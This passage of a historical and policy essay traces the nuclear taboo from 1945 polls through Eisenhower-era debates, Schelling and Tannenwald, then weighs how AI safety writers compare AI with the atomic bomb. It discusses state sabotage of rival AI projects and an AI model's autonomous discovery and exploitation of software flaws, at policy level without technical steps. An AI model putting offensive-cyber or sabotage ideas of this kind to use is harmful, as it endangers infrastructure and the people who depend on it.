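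Most of the public approved too. In a Gallup poll of 26 August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings and 10 percent disapproved. A comparable figure for Britain was 72 percent. Elmo Roper's poll for *Fortune* that autumn offered more choices. About 54 percent said the United States should have used the two bombs just as it did, and another 23 percent said it should have quickly dropped many more before Japan had a chance to surrender.

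American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* (2026) reports that in the same August poll, half of Americans opposed using poison gas against the Japanese, even if it would have reduced American casualties. Many people must therefore have approved of destroying two cities with atomic bombs while rejecting gas. This is some of the best evidence that people do not rank weapons simply by how much damage they do. In 1945 there was already a rule against gas but none against the atomic bomb.

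Opinion about the bomb soon became less favourable. Cillessen reports that in September 1945, 69 percent of Americans thought its development was a good thing and 17 percent a bad thing. By October 1947 the figures were 55 and 38 percent. But 70 percent wanted the country to keep making bombs, which means many people who regretted the weapon still wanted the country to have it.

### Truman keeps the bomb under civilian control

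In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, the armed services asked Truman for custody of the atomic bombs, which the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, wrote in his diary that Truman told the meeting the bomb "isn't a military weapon". Truman said it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

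The National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), a shorter account of the meeting, does not include this remark. In it, Lilienthal argues that the bomb was "not simply another weapon", and Truman says only that the responsibility for using it was his and that he proposed to keep it. The two accounts are compatible, but Truman's famous words come from the diary of Lilienthal, who agreed with them. Lilienthal's notes, also at the National Security Archive, include a complaint from the other side. Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, objected that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy was being spent on weapons, which made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them.

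Truman left the bombs with the commission, but he never promised not to use them. According to CrimeReads, after a briefing on new tests that May, he said the stockpile was enough to "wipe out a good part of the world", and that if Stalin could see one of the bombs there would be no question of another war. In a draft policy that year, officials of the National Security Council, which advises the president, called it imprudent to prescribe or prohibit the use of any weapon in advance. Under Truman, the atomic bomb differed from other weapons in who held it and who could order its use.

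### Dulles and the "false distinction"

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, during the Korean War. At a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on 11 February, he suggested considering small atomic weapons against communist troops near Kaesong, who had filled an area of about 28 square miles that was off limits to attack because of the truce talks. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, spoke about the moral problem and about Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. He thought the United States should try to break down this "false distinction". The phrase comes from the note-taker's summary, so Dulles may not have used those exact words.

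Seven weeks later, on 31 March, Eisenhower and Dulles were in complete agreement that "somehow or other" they would have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, according to the minutes of the National Security Council. Eisenhower saw few good targets in Korea, but thought using atomic weapons would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory. State Department records show that at another meeting he thought they might be cheaper than conventional weapons against troops in dugouts, especially given the cost of shipping ammunition from America. Yet on 31 March he also worried about allies who expected their own countries to be the battlefield in an atomic war, and Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion at the time.

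In October, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson took Royall's complaint to the National Security Council, asking whether the government intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. Eisenhower told the military to count on them in a general war but not in "minor affairs". He added that nothing would upset the world as much as an announcement that the United States had decided to use them.

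At the end of the month the National Security Council adopted a new basic policy, NSC 162/2. Robert Cutler, who presented it to the council, listed the "normalization of atomic weapons" among the matters it covered. Under the approved text, the United States would, in the event of hostilities, "consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions". The next item barred officials from making this public without further discussion, a restriction no government would need for the use of artillery.

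Officials also disagreed about what the sentence meant. Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, explained that the State Department took it mainly as permission for the military to plan on having the weapons. The department wanted the president to still decide in each war whether to use them, considering whether they would spread the fighting or drive away the country's allies, though it had no doubt about retaliating after "an atomic Pearl Harbor".

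The allies were not persuaded either. When Eisenhower and Dulles met the British and French leaders in Bermuda that December, both allies stubbornly resisted any automatic use of atomic weapons, even if the communists broke the truce in Korea. Dulles told the National Security Council that Churchill expected "a world-wide revulsion" if the United States used them first. Churchill also feared Soviet retaliation against British cities. In his last talk with Eisenhower, he seemed less worried about the use of the weapons than about an announcement, and thought the Americans should plan for their use without talking about it.

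At a news conference on 16 March 1955, during a crisis over islands off the Chinese coast, Eisenhower said that where the targets and purposes were strictly military, he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else". A week later a reporter asked him to reconcile this with his earlier remark that they were too destructive for police actions. Eisenhower (1955), in *The President's News Conference*, answered that police actions were not war. In war, he saw no objection to using a large explosion "as freely as a small explosion", provided the weapon could be limited to military use. Moments later he called atomic war "too horrible for man to endure". Asked whether he would use such weapons to defend the islands, he said he could not answer in advance.

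Senator Mike Mansfield attacked this as a "dangerous new doctrine" that might lead to national suicide, according to Papers Past's *Use of Atom Weapons*. The policy also had a practical effect that was harder to reverse. The Press' *Atomic War* (1955) reported from Washington that the government could no longer defend the islands effectively without atomic weapons. A country that gives up enough conventional forces because it plans to use nuclear ones may find in a crisis that it has no other choice.

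The Eisenhower administration had the formal power to make nuclear weapons ordinary, but it failed to do so. Even its own rules kept them separate from other weapons. The 1956 policy, which Wellerstein (2020) quotes in *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, was to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons", but it required the president's authority to use them, whereas a soldier can fire a bullet without it.

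### Why "none" is an easy limit to find

Schelling offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to think nuclear weapons are immoral. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered two enemies who both want to keep a war limited but cannot negotiate. Each will respect a limit only if it expects the other to, so they must settle on the same one, and it has to stand out to both of them.

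A limit of five bombs does not stand out, because nobody can say why it should be five and not six. The same is true of a rule that allows bombs of up to one kiloton, or bombs used only on a country's own territory, but a limit of zero needs no explanation. Schelling's example was poison gas in the Second World War. The two sides in Europe could have allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, and such rules might have made military sense. But neither side could count on the other to think of the same rule, whereas "no gas" was obvious to both.

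He concluded, "What makes atomic weapons different is a powerful tradition that they are different." On this account, it makes sense to refuse to use even a very small nuclear weapon that would do no more harm than ordinary bombs, because using it would destroy the one limit everybody recognises, and the next possible limit would be much less clear. The tradition gets stronger each time a government passes up a chance to use the weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* treats the American decision not to use them in Korea as the precedent for later restraint.

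Without such a limit, attacks can escalate, as they did in the air war against Germany and Japan. American commanders went from precise attacks to burning whole cities without ever having to cross a line as clear as the one between using no atomic bombs and using one.

Stimson doubted that the caution that had kept countries from using gas would also keep them from using the atomic bomb. Schelling's argument applies to both weapons, though the atomic bomb was at a disadvantage in 1945 because the United States had already used it.

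### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald thinks this leaves out morality. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) she argues that a strong moral expectation developed after 1945 that countries must not use nuclear weapons, even where they would be militarily useful. She distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used them since. Protest movements, governments without nuclear weapons and Soviet diplomacy helped to spread it. In her account, American leaders in the 1950s mostly experienced the taboo as pressure from other people, but by the Gulf War of 1991 many American leaders shared it.

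The minutes of 1953 support the first part of her account unusually well. Dulles wanted to get rid of the taboo and was speaking in private, so he had no reason to exaggerate its strength, yet he admitted that world opinion ruled out using the bomb. But the allies' objections were partly practical as well as moral, because they feared that a nuclear war would destroy their own cities. Eisenhower also doubted that Korea had many good targets, so the bomb might have gone unused there even without a taboo.

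The Gulf War has the same difficulty. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his memoirs that he had his staff study nuclear options against Iraq. They concluded that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to do serious damage to a single armoured division spread out in the desert. Powell's reluctance could therefore have come from a moral norm, military calculation, or both.

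Some scholars prefer to speak of a tradition of non-use, which leaders follow because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a bad precedent. *Containing the Atom* names the taboo and this tradition as the two key explanations for non-use. They lead to different predictions for cases where a nuclear weapon would clearly work best. Someone who thinks using it is simply wrong should still refuse, while someone who is weighing the consequences might not.

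### What people choose in experiments

Few historical cases differ only in the military advantage of nuclear weapons, so researchers have created such cases in surveys. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a representative sample of American adults a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. In the story, the United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers randomly varied the conventional attack's chance of success and kept the nuclear attack's at 90 percent.

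For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015 about an updated version of the dilemma of 1945. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and an American invasion had stalled. The United States could march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad. The researchers varied the type of attack and the number of civilians it would kill.

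| Situation | Attack | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Syria: conventional attack 90 percent likely to succeed | Nuclear | about 19 percent |
| Syria: conventional attack 70 percent likely to succeed | Nuclear | about 39 percent |
| Syria: conventional attack 45 percent likely to succeed | Nuclear | about 51 percent |
| Iran: 100,000 civilians killed | Nuclear | about 56 percent |
| Iran: 2 million civilians killed | Nuclear | about 48 percent |
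| Iran: 100,000 civilians killed | Conventional | about 67 percent |

Most of these people did not treat nuclear use as forbidden. In the Syrian case, half of them chose a nuclear strike once it was twice as likely to work. In the Iranian case, a majority preferred to kill 100,000 civilians with a nuclear weapon, and multiplying the deaths by twenty lowered support by only about eight percentage points. About 59 percent said they would approve of the nuclear attack in either case if the president ordered it.

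But the results also show some aversion to the weapon itself. Only a fifth of people chose the nuclear attack on the Syrian laboratory when the alternative was equally effective. If they had been indifferent, roughly half would have chosen it. In the Iranian case, support for killing 100,000 civilians was about 11 points higher when the bombs were conventional. The number of deaths was the same, so the gap measures aversion to nuclear weapons themselves.

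Press, Sagan and Valentino also found that people who opposed the nuclear attack did so mainly because it might encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This reasoning is close to Schelling's and suggests that the public's restraint depends more on concern about precedent than on a moral rule.

A later study, *Kettles of Hawks* by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), found that many people in Britain, France, Israel and the United States would support a nuclear strike when it had a military advantage. But people's answers to a short story evidently change easily. *Still Taboo?* by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that Americans became less willing to support nuclear use after reading vivid descriptions of its effects. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) reran the conventional version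 of the Iranian case and found that support fell when they first asked people about the laws of war.

More importantly, the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of American war games from the Cold War in which officials and experts played the leaders. These players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey respondents, though their reasons included fear of escalation as well as moral norms. The surveys are good evidence that the public might support a president who used a nuclear weapon, but weak evidence about whether a president would want to use one.

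Even so, public attitudes have clearly changed. Sagan and Valentino repeated Roper's 1945 question and found that only about 28 percent of Americans now thought the United States should have used the two bombs as it did. Fewer than 3 percent wished it had dropped many more. People seem to judge the bombings of 1945 more harshly than a nuclear strike in an imaginary war in which their own soldiers are dying.

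### Whether the line depends on physics

Someone who thinks that physics made the difference can accept most of this and reply that physics limited where people could draw the line. Enemies can keep to a limit without discussing it only if it follows a distinction both can see. Fission provides one, because an explosion either involves a nuclear chain reaction or does not, and radioactive debris can reveal a nuclear explosion from far away. The United States learned of the first Soviet test this way.

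The reply is right, but a visible boundary does not by itself produce a rule. Napalm is also easy to recognise, yet nobody in 1945 treated it as a separate class of weapon. Gordin asks why people worry about the spread of nuclear weapons and not of napalm or cluster bombs. The obvious answer is that nuclear weapons can do far more damage. Damage was also Truman's reason for stopping the bombing on 10 August, when he spoke of another 100,000 dead.

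Yet the amount of damage does not explain why the limit is zero. The smallest American warhead of the early 1960s had a yield of roughly 20 tons of TNT. By the two-thirds rule, it would do about as much blast damage as seven one-ton bombs, close to the load a single B-29 carried to Tokyo. It would also give off dangerous radiation, but over a small area. Firing one in a war would still have broken the rule against using nuclear weapons, which covers all of them, not just those that can destroy a city.

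It is harder to say how much the norm owes to the growth of the arsenals. Eisenhower and Dulles were trying to get atomic weapons treated as ordinary in the same years that the United States and the Soviet Union were testing hydrogen bombs, so their effort may have failed as much from fear of the new weapons as from any moral belief. But the outcome also depended on when the war with Japan ended. If the war had lasted until the new year and Truman had let the generals continue, American crews might have dropped more than a dozen atomic bombs. After that, no use at all would have been a much less obvious place to draw the line.

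## How AI safety writers use the argument

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic began to warn that AI models might help someone make a biological weapon. Its head, Dario Amodei, recalls in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that sceptics answered that all the necessary information was already on Google. De Seversky had made a similar argument about Hiroshima when he said that two hundred B-29s with incendiaries could have done the same damage. Amodei disputes the sceptics' facts, because he thinks some key steps and much of the practical know-how were never on Google. The history of the atomic bomb offers another reply, which accepts the sceptics' facts but rejects their conclusion.

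### The argument in four steps

AI writers seldom set out the whole argument, so this version is a reconstruction.

1. Before August 1945, fleets of bombers could already destroy a city in a night.
2. The atomic bomb still changed war, because it changed what it cost to destroy a city, how long it took, how well a country could defend itself and who could do it.
3. So the fact that people can already do some kind of harm does not show that a new way of doing it is harmless.
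4. AI changes the same things for kinds of harm that used to require experts or governments.

The first step is documented. The second is well supported on speed and defence, although the United States needed about a decade to build enough bombs to destroy a whole country. It is weakest on who could cause such destruction, because at first fewer governments had the atomic bomb than had large fleets of bombers.

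The third step follows, but its conclusion is modest. One counterexample refutes the claim that a technology can't be a special threat if people could already do the same harm. It does not show that AI is dangerous, and a sceptic can still say that such technologies usually matter little. The sceptic could cite the V-2 rocket, which flew faster than any bomber and which nobody could shoot down. It did not change the war, and it probably cost Germany more than the damage it did.

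The fourth step therefore needs evidence that the events of 1945 cannot provide, about what AI lets people do and how much harm would follow.

In these steps, the bomb is an example of a difference in degree becoming a difference in kind. AI writers also use it as a measure of the stakes and a model for strategy.

### A measure of what is at stake

The best-known comparison of AI with nuclear weapons uses none of the four steps. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be given the same kind of global priority as "pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

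The sentence compares priorities, and one of its examples, pandemics, is not a weapon. A person could therefore sign it without thinking that AI resembles the bomb in any way except how bad the worst outcome might be. But the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about size that the signatories had not made.

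Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses the bomb in the same way. He thinks AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, though not its physics, because both could cause irreversible catastrophes. He also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and earlier waves of computing, and expects most of its effects to be governable. Such comparisons show how seriously a writer takes the worst case, but they give no reason to think it likely.

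### The hydrogen bomb again

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the few AI writers to start from the Tokyo raids. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he grants that the atomic bomb only did in one device what hundreds of bombers had done, calling it "a more efficient bombing campaign". He calls the hydrogen bomb "a country-annihilating device". He therefore accepts the first step of the argument but, like Churchill, dates the new kind of threat to the 1950s.

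He compares the atomic bomb to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human expert, and the hydrogen bomb to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any human. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. Once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run perhaps 100 million copies, which might make ten years of progress in one year.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the hydrogen bomb is a clever reply to people who object that models only do what humans can do. He can agree that this is true of every model up to human level and still expect it to stop being true soon afterwards, much as Blackett's arithmetic went out of date within a few years. But his claim about later models is a forecast, and the hydrogen bomb shows only that a second jump can follow a first.

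He also measures the hydrogen bomb by its energy, which he says exceeded that of all the bombs of the Second World War. By the two-thirds rule, however, the ten-megaton bomb of 1952 would do as much blast damage as about 46,000 well-spread one-ton bombs, while Britain and the United States dropped 2.69 million tons of bombs in the European theatre alone. The 1952 bomb would destroy roughly 360 square miles, an area the size of a very large city rather than a country.

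He is more careful about AI. He thinks a million times more research effort might speed up progress only about tenfold, mainly because the AI copies would have to share the computers on which they test ideas. That is a much smaller gain than the two-thirds rule gives for bombs, where a million times the yield destroys 10,000 times the area. A tenfold speed-up would still be enough for his argument.

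### Easy nukes

The atomic bomb is a poor precedent for a technology that gives destructive power to ordinary people. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore imagined a history in which ordinary people could make nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of metal, some glass and a battery had been enough to build a bomb.

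In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. The government could have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

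The bomb in this story is as powerful as a real one, and the only change is that far more people can make it. That alone is enough to destroy a civilisation. If 100 million people could build one and one in a million of them wanted to destroy a city, about 100 cities would be destroyed, even though no single person could destroy more than a few.

Bostrom counts a technology as this kind of vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. He defines the devastation of civilisation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's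 economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom leaves open whether any technology like the "easy nukes" of his thought experiment exists. The economist Robin Hanson notes this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, and adds that Bostrom's paper came out when many people in technology were claiming that the real world was moving towards easy nukes. Hanson also wants more attention to the dangers of stronger government, since Bostrom's remedies include much more policing and surveillance. The thought experiment shows that wider access can be disastrous even if the weapon stays the same, but it does not show whether AI widens access that much.

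In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside first mention the bomb to show how much is at stake, because they expect AI to have "destructive potential similar to nuclear weapons". But their argument about biology resembles Bostrom's. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skill and equipment to create new pathogens, and argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number. By their reasoning, if AI multiplied the number by a hundred, the risk would rise a hundredfold.

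This assumes that the newcomers would be as likely to attack as the people who already have the skill. Amodei thinks they would be more likely to. Someone who can make a dangerous virus today is probably a trained biologist with a career to lose, while the people who most want to kill strangers tend to lack the patience and skill. He worries that AI could give those people a biologist's abilities, in which case the risk would grow faster than the number of people able to attack.

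Amodei borrows the contrast with the bomb from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy. Joy pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and predicted that newer technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials". Of the three uses of the bomb, this is the one in which a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind, although Amodei makes the argument by saying how AI differs from the bomb. He also uses the bomb as a measure of stakes, without naming it, when he imagines an official describing very powerful AI as the most serious national security threat "in a century, possibly ever", since the past century includes the whole nuclear age.

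Someone with instructions for making a virus would still need DNA, and companies that sell DNA to order could refuse dangerous requests. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, so this barrier was already low without AI. He thinks the best objection is that even people who could use biological weapons may not want to, because the weapons may infect the attacker, take months to make and kill indiscriminately. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he thinks the risk becomes serious when added up over several years and millions of people.

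### A model for strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes much more use of the comparison. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they think comparisons with electricity or the printing press miss its importance for national security.

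*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls its central idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. If one country tries to build superintelligence before its rivals, it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and become able to dominate everyone else. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, by secretly corrupting the training of its models or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If each country expects this, none will make the attempt. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep the stalemate stable, it recommends that governments agree on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what goes on in them.

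They also borrow the idea of nonproliferation. They want governments to track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states, just as states limited the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium.

The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests. Brodie wanted a country to be able to hit back after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come before the superintelligence exists. Preventive attack is a closer precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed bombing the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government planning a superintelligence project might conclude that its rivals would not act either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that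 damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument better, because it shows that states will sabotage a rival's programme when they can do so without open war.

Writers who use the nuclear comparison to support a strategy need it to hold in more respects than those who use it only as a warning. Someone can believe that AI might kill as many people as a nuclear war and still doubt that governments could detect a rival's project, judge how close it was to success and stop it in time.

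### Trying the list on software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave about fifty companies access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before other people had similar tools.

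*Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan 2026), published nine days later, is the fullest recent use of the argument. Naveen Krishnan, an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve who was giving his own views, wrote that the atomic bomb "was not just a 'bigger bomb'" because it let a state coerce others without first defeating them in battle. Schelling thought the same. Krishnan believes that Mythos offers nearly anyone a power to coerce that only the strongest governments used to have. He leaves out the fleets of bombers but includes the second and fourth steps of the argument, and he says he is not claiming that Mythos is as destructive as the bomb.

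The seven ways in which a weapon can be new give a more detailed test.

| Way to be new | What AI changes in finding software flaws | Does it match the atomic bomb? |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | No attack through a software flaw has killed people on a nuclear scale | Only the bomb of 1945, which added little at first |
| Damage per attacker | One person can find many more flaws | Partly, since a flaw is not yet damage |
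| Cost | Training a model is expensive, but using it is cheap | Yes, except that a stolen model is far cheaper to copy than a bomb |
| Speed | A search that took experts weeks can take a night | Yes for preparing an attack, less clearly for the attack itself |
| Chance of defence | Attackers gain, but defenders can use the same tool | Partly |
| Who can do it | People without security training can find serious flaws | No, but it matches "easy nukes" |
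| Kind of injury | Theft, extortion and shutdowns, as before | No |

The evidence is strongest on how quickly the model can produce a software attack and who can use it to do so. Anthropic had engineers "with no formal security training" ask the model to look for flaws that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, they had a complete, working attack the next morning. Krishnan reports that within a day the model also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers.

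Progress has been fast too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or nearly threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

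A sceptic can still say that people could do all this before. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Anthropic's own statement that models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, which means some humans were still better. By the third step of the argument, this doesn't make the model harmless.

But it is also unclear how often a shortage of skilled people holds attackers back. Krishnan's example of a major attack by criminals is the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attackers got in with a password from an earlier data breach, so they did not need to discover a flaw.

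Krishnan argues that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to repair them all, and Hendrycks and colleagues make the same argument. If a program has 100 serious flaws and its makers have a 99 percent chance of repairing each one, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one remains. Brodie reasoned the same way about bombers, but his conclusion depended on each bomber being able to destroy a city. London withstood about 2,300 flying bombs with ordinary warheads, and most computer break-ins are more like those bombs. An attack on a power grid could be much worse, since some large transformers take years to replace.

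Repairing a software flaw also does more than shooting down a bomber, because it stops everyone who would have used that flaw. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects intelligence agencies to lose sources of information as companies find and fix many flaws that the agencies have secretly used for years. Building an atomic bomb did not disable anyone else's.

However, repairs only help once they are installed. Krishnan wrote that developers had fixed fewer than one percent of the flaws Mythos had found, and that many hospitals and water companies could not act quickly even if they knew about the flaws in their systems. Anthropic estimated that others would have similar models within six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027.

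The security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan are less alarmed. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, they call Mythos "a real but incremental step". They expect defenders of phones, browsers and large internet services to gain the advantage eventually, but foresee perhaps a few years of constant attacks on cars, transformers and old banking systems, which are harder to repair. They also say that people underestimate large changes that arrive in small steps, and that models from five years earlier could not have found the flaws Mythos found. On their account, AI could greatly change computer security without a single event like Hiroshima.

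In January, before his company announced Mythos, Amodei already expected AI-led cyberattacks to become a serious and unprecedented threat. But he worried more about biology, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

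## Why critics reject the comparison with AI

Critics reject the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb for conflicting reasons. Some think the comparison makes a widely useful technology look like a weapon. Others distrust any claim that a technology is different in kind, because the claim can be used to dismiss every precedent. Some of the people most afraid of AI think the comparison understates the danger, because a bomb cannot make plans or design a better bomb.

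### AI as something like electricity

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal despite their importance. General-purpose technologies like these, which people use across the whole economy, change things slowly because people have to invent the methods, turn them into products, adopt them and reorganise work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also argue that AI does good or harm only once somebody deploys it, so people have many chances to intervene.

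The atomic bomb skipped most of those stages. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, and the US government was the only customer that had to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the comparison with nuclear weapons only for military AI, which their essay does not cover. For accidents with otherwise harmless AI products, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Governments did not race to build reactors as they had raced to build nuclear weapons. A reactor accident affects people nearby, and in many countries a public backlash severely limited the industry. If AI accidents have similar effects, companies have a reason to be careful even while they compete.

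Nuclear reactors are easier to separate from weapons than AI products are. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can look for those two activities. No such step separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, and a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Nuclear power is therefore a reasonable comparison for accidents but a poor one for deliberate misuse.

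Leaving out military AI is also a bigger omission than it looks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The reply pointed out that the American military depends on civilian AI companies, and that the Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. If armed forces and hospitals use the same models, a military race will affect how carefully companies build those models.

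### Whether anyone could lock it up

Several heads of AI companies have suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) gives three reasons why this would not work.

Critics such as Horowitz and Kahn begin by arguing that AI has wider uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and weapons are still the most important use of fission in world politics, while most uses of AI will be commercial. Horowitz and Kahn take seriously the fear that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but they note that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to build, and nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons.

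The critics also argue that governments cannot easily keep AI from others. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only because its members control plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best ones with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken large numbers of chips to China, better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs, and anyone can copy a finished model.

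Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips. They call the need for a scarce physical input the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies, and say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The history of the bomb supports them, because the industry that turned uranium into bomb material was much harder to obtain than the uranium. Chip factories are a similar obstacle to training a leading model, but not to running one after its makers have released it.

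Horowitz and Kahn's last reason is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The claim about nuclear weapons is only partly true. The first few can matter enormously, but the handful that the United States had in 1946 could not have done what the thousands it built later could, and both superpowers kept building more long after their first. Horowitz and Kahn also acknowledge that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, might give its owner a lasting advantage all at once.

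Klyman and Piliero's article lists ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The similarities include catastrophic risk, military uses and arms races. Six of the differences appear below, along with what each would mean if AI were also very dangerous.

| How AI differs, according to Klyman and Piliero | What would follow if AI were very dangerous |
|---|---|
| Its development is decentralised | Two governments could not settle the matter between them |
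| It is often openly available | Nobody could recall a model after its release |
| It is becoming much cheaper | More people could misuse it each year |
| Its advantages do not plateau | Rivals would have more reason to keep racing |
| It is general-purpose | Strict controls would also stop a lot of useful work |
| It has not yet caused mass deaths | Governments would feel less pressure to act |

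Most of these differences make AI harder to control than the bomb, and none makes it safer, except perhaps the absence of mass deaths so far. The most troubling difference is that AI may have no plateau. Brodie thought that extra bombs would add little beyond a certain number, so both sides could stop building them at that point. AI developers would have no similar stopping point if a better model is always worth having.

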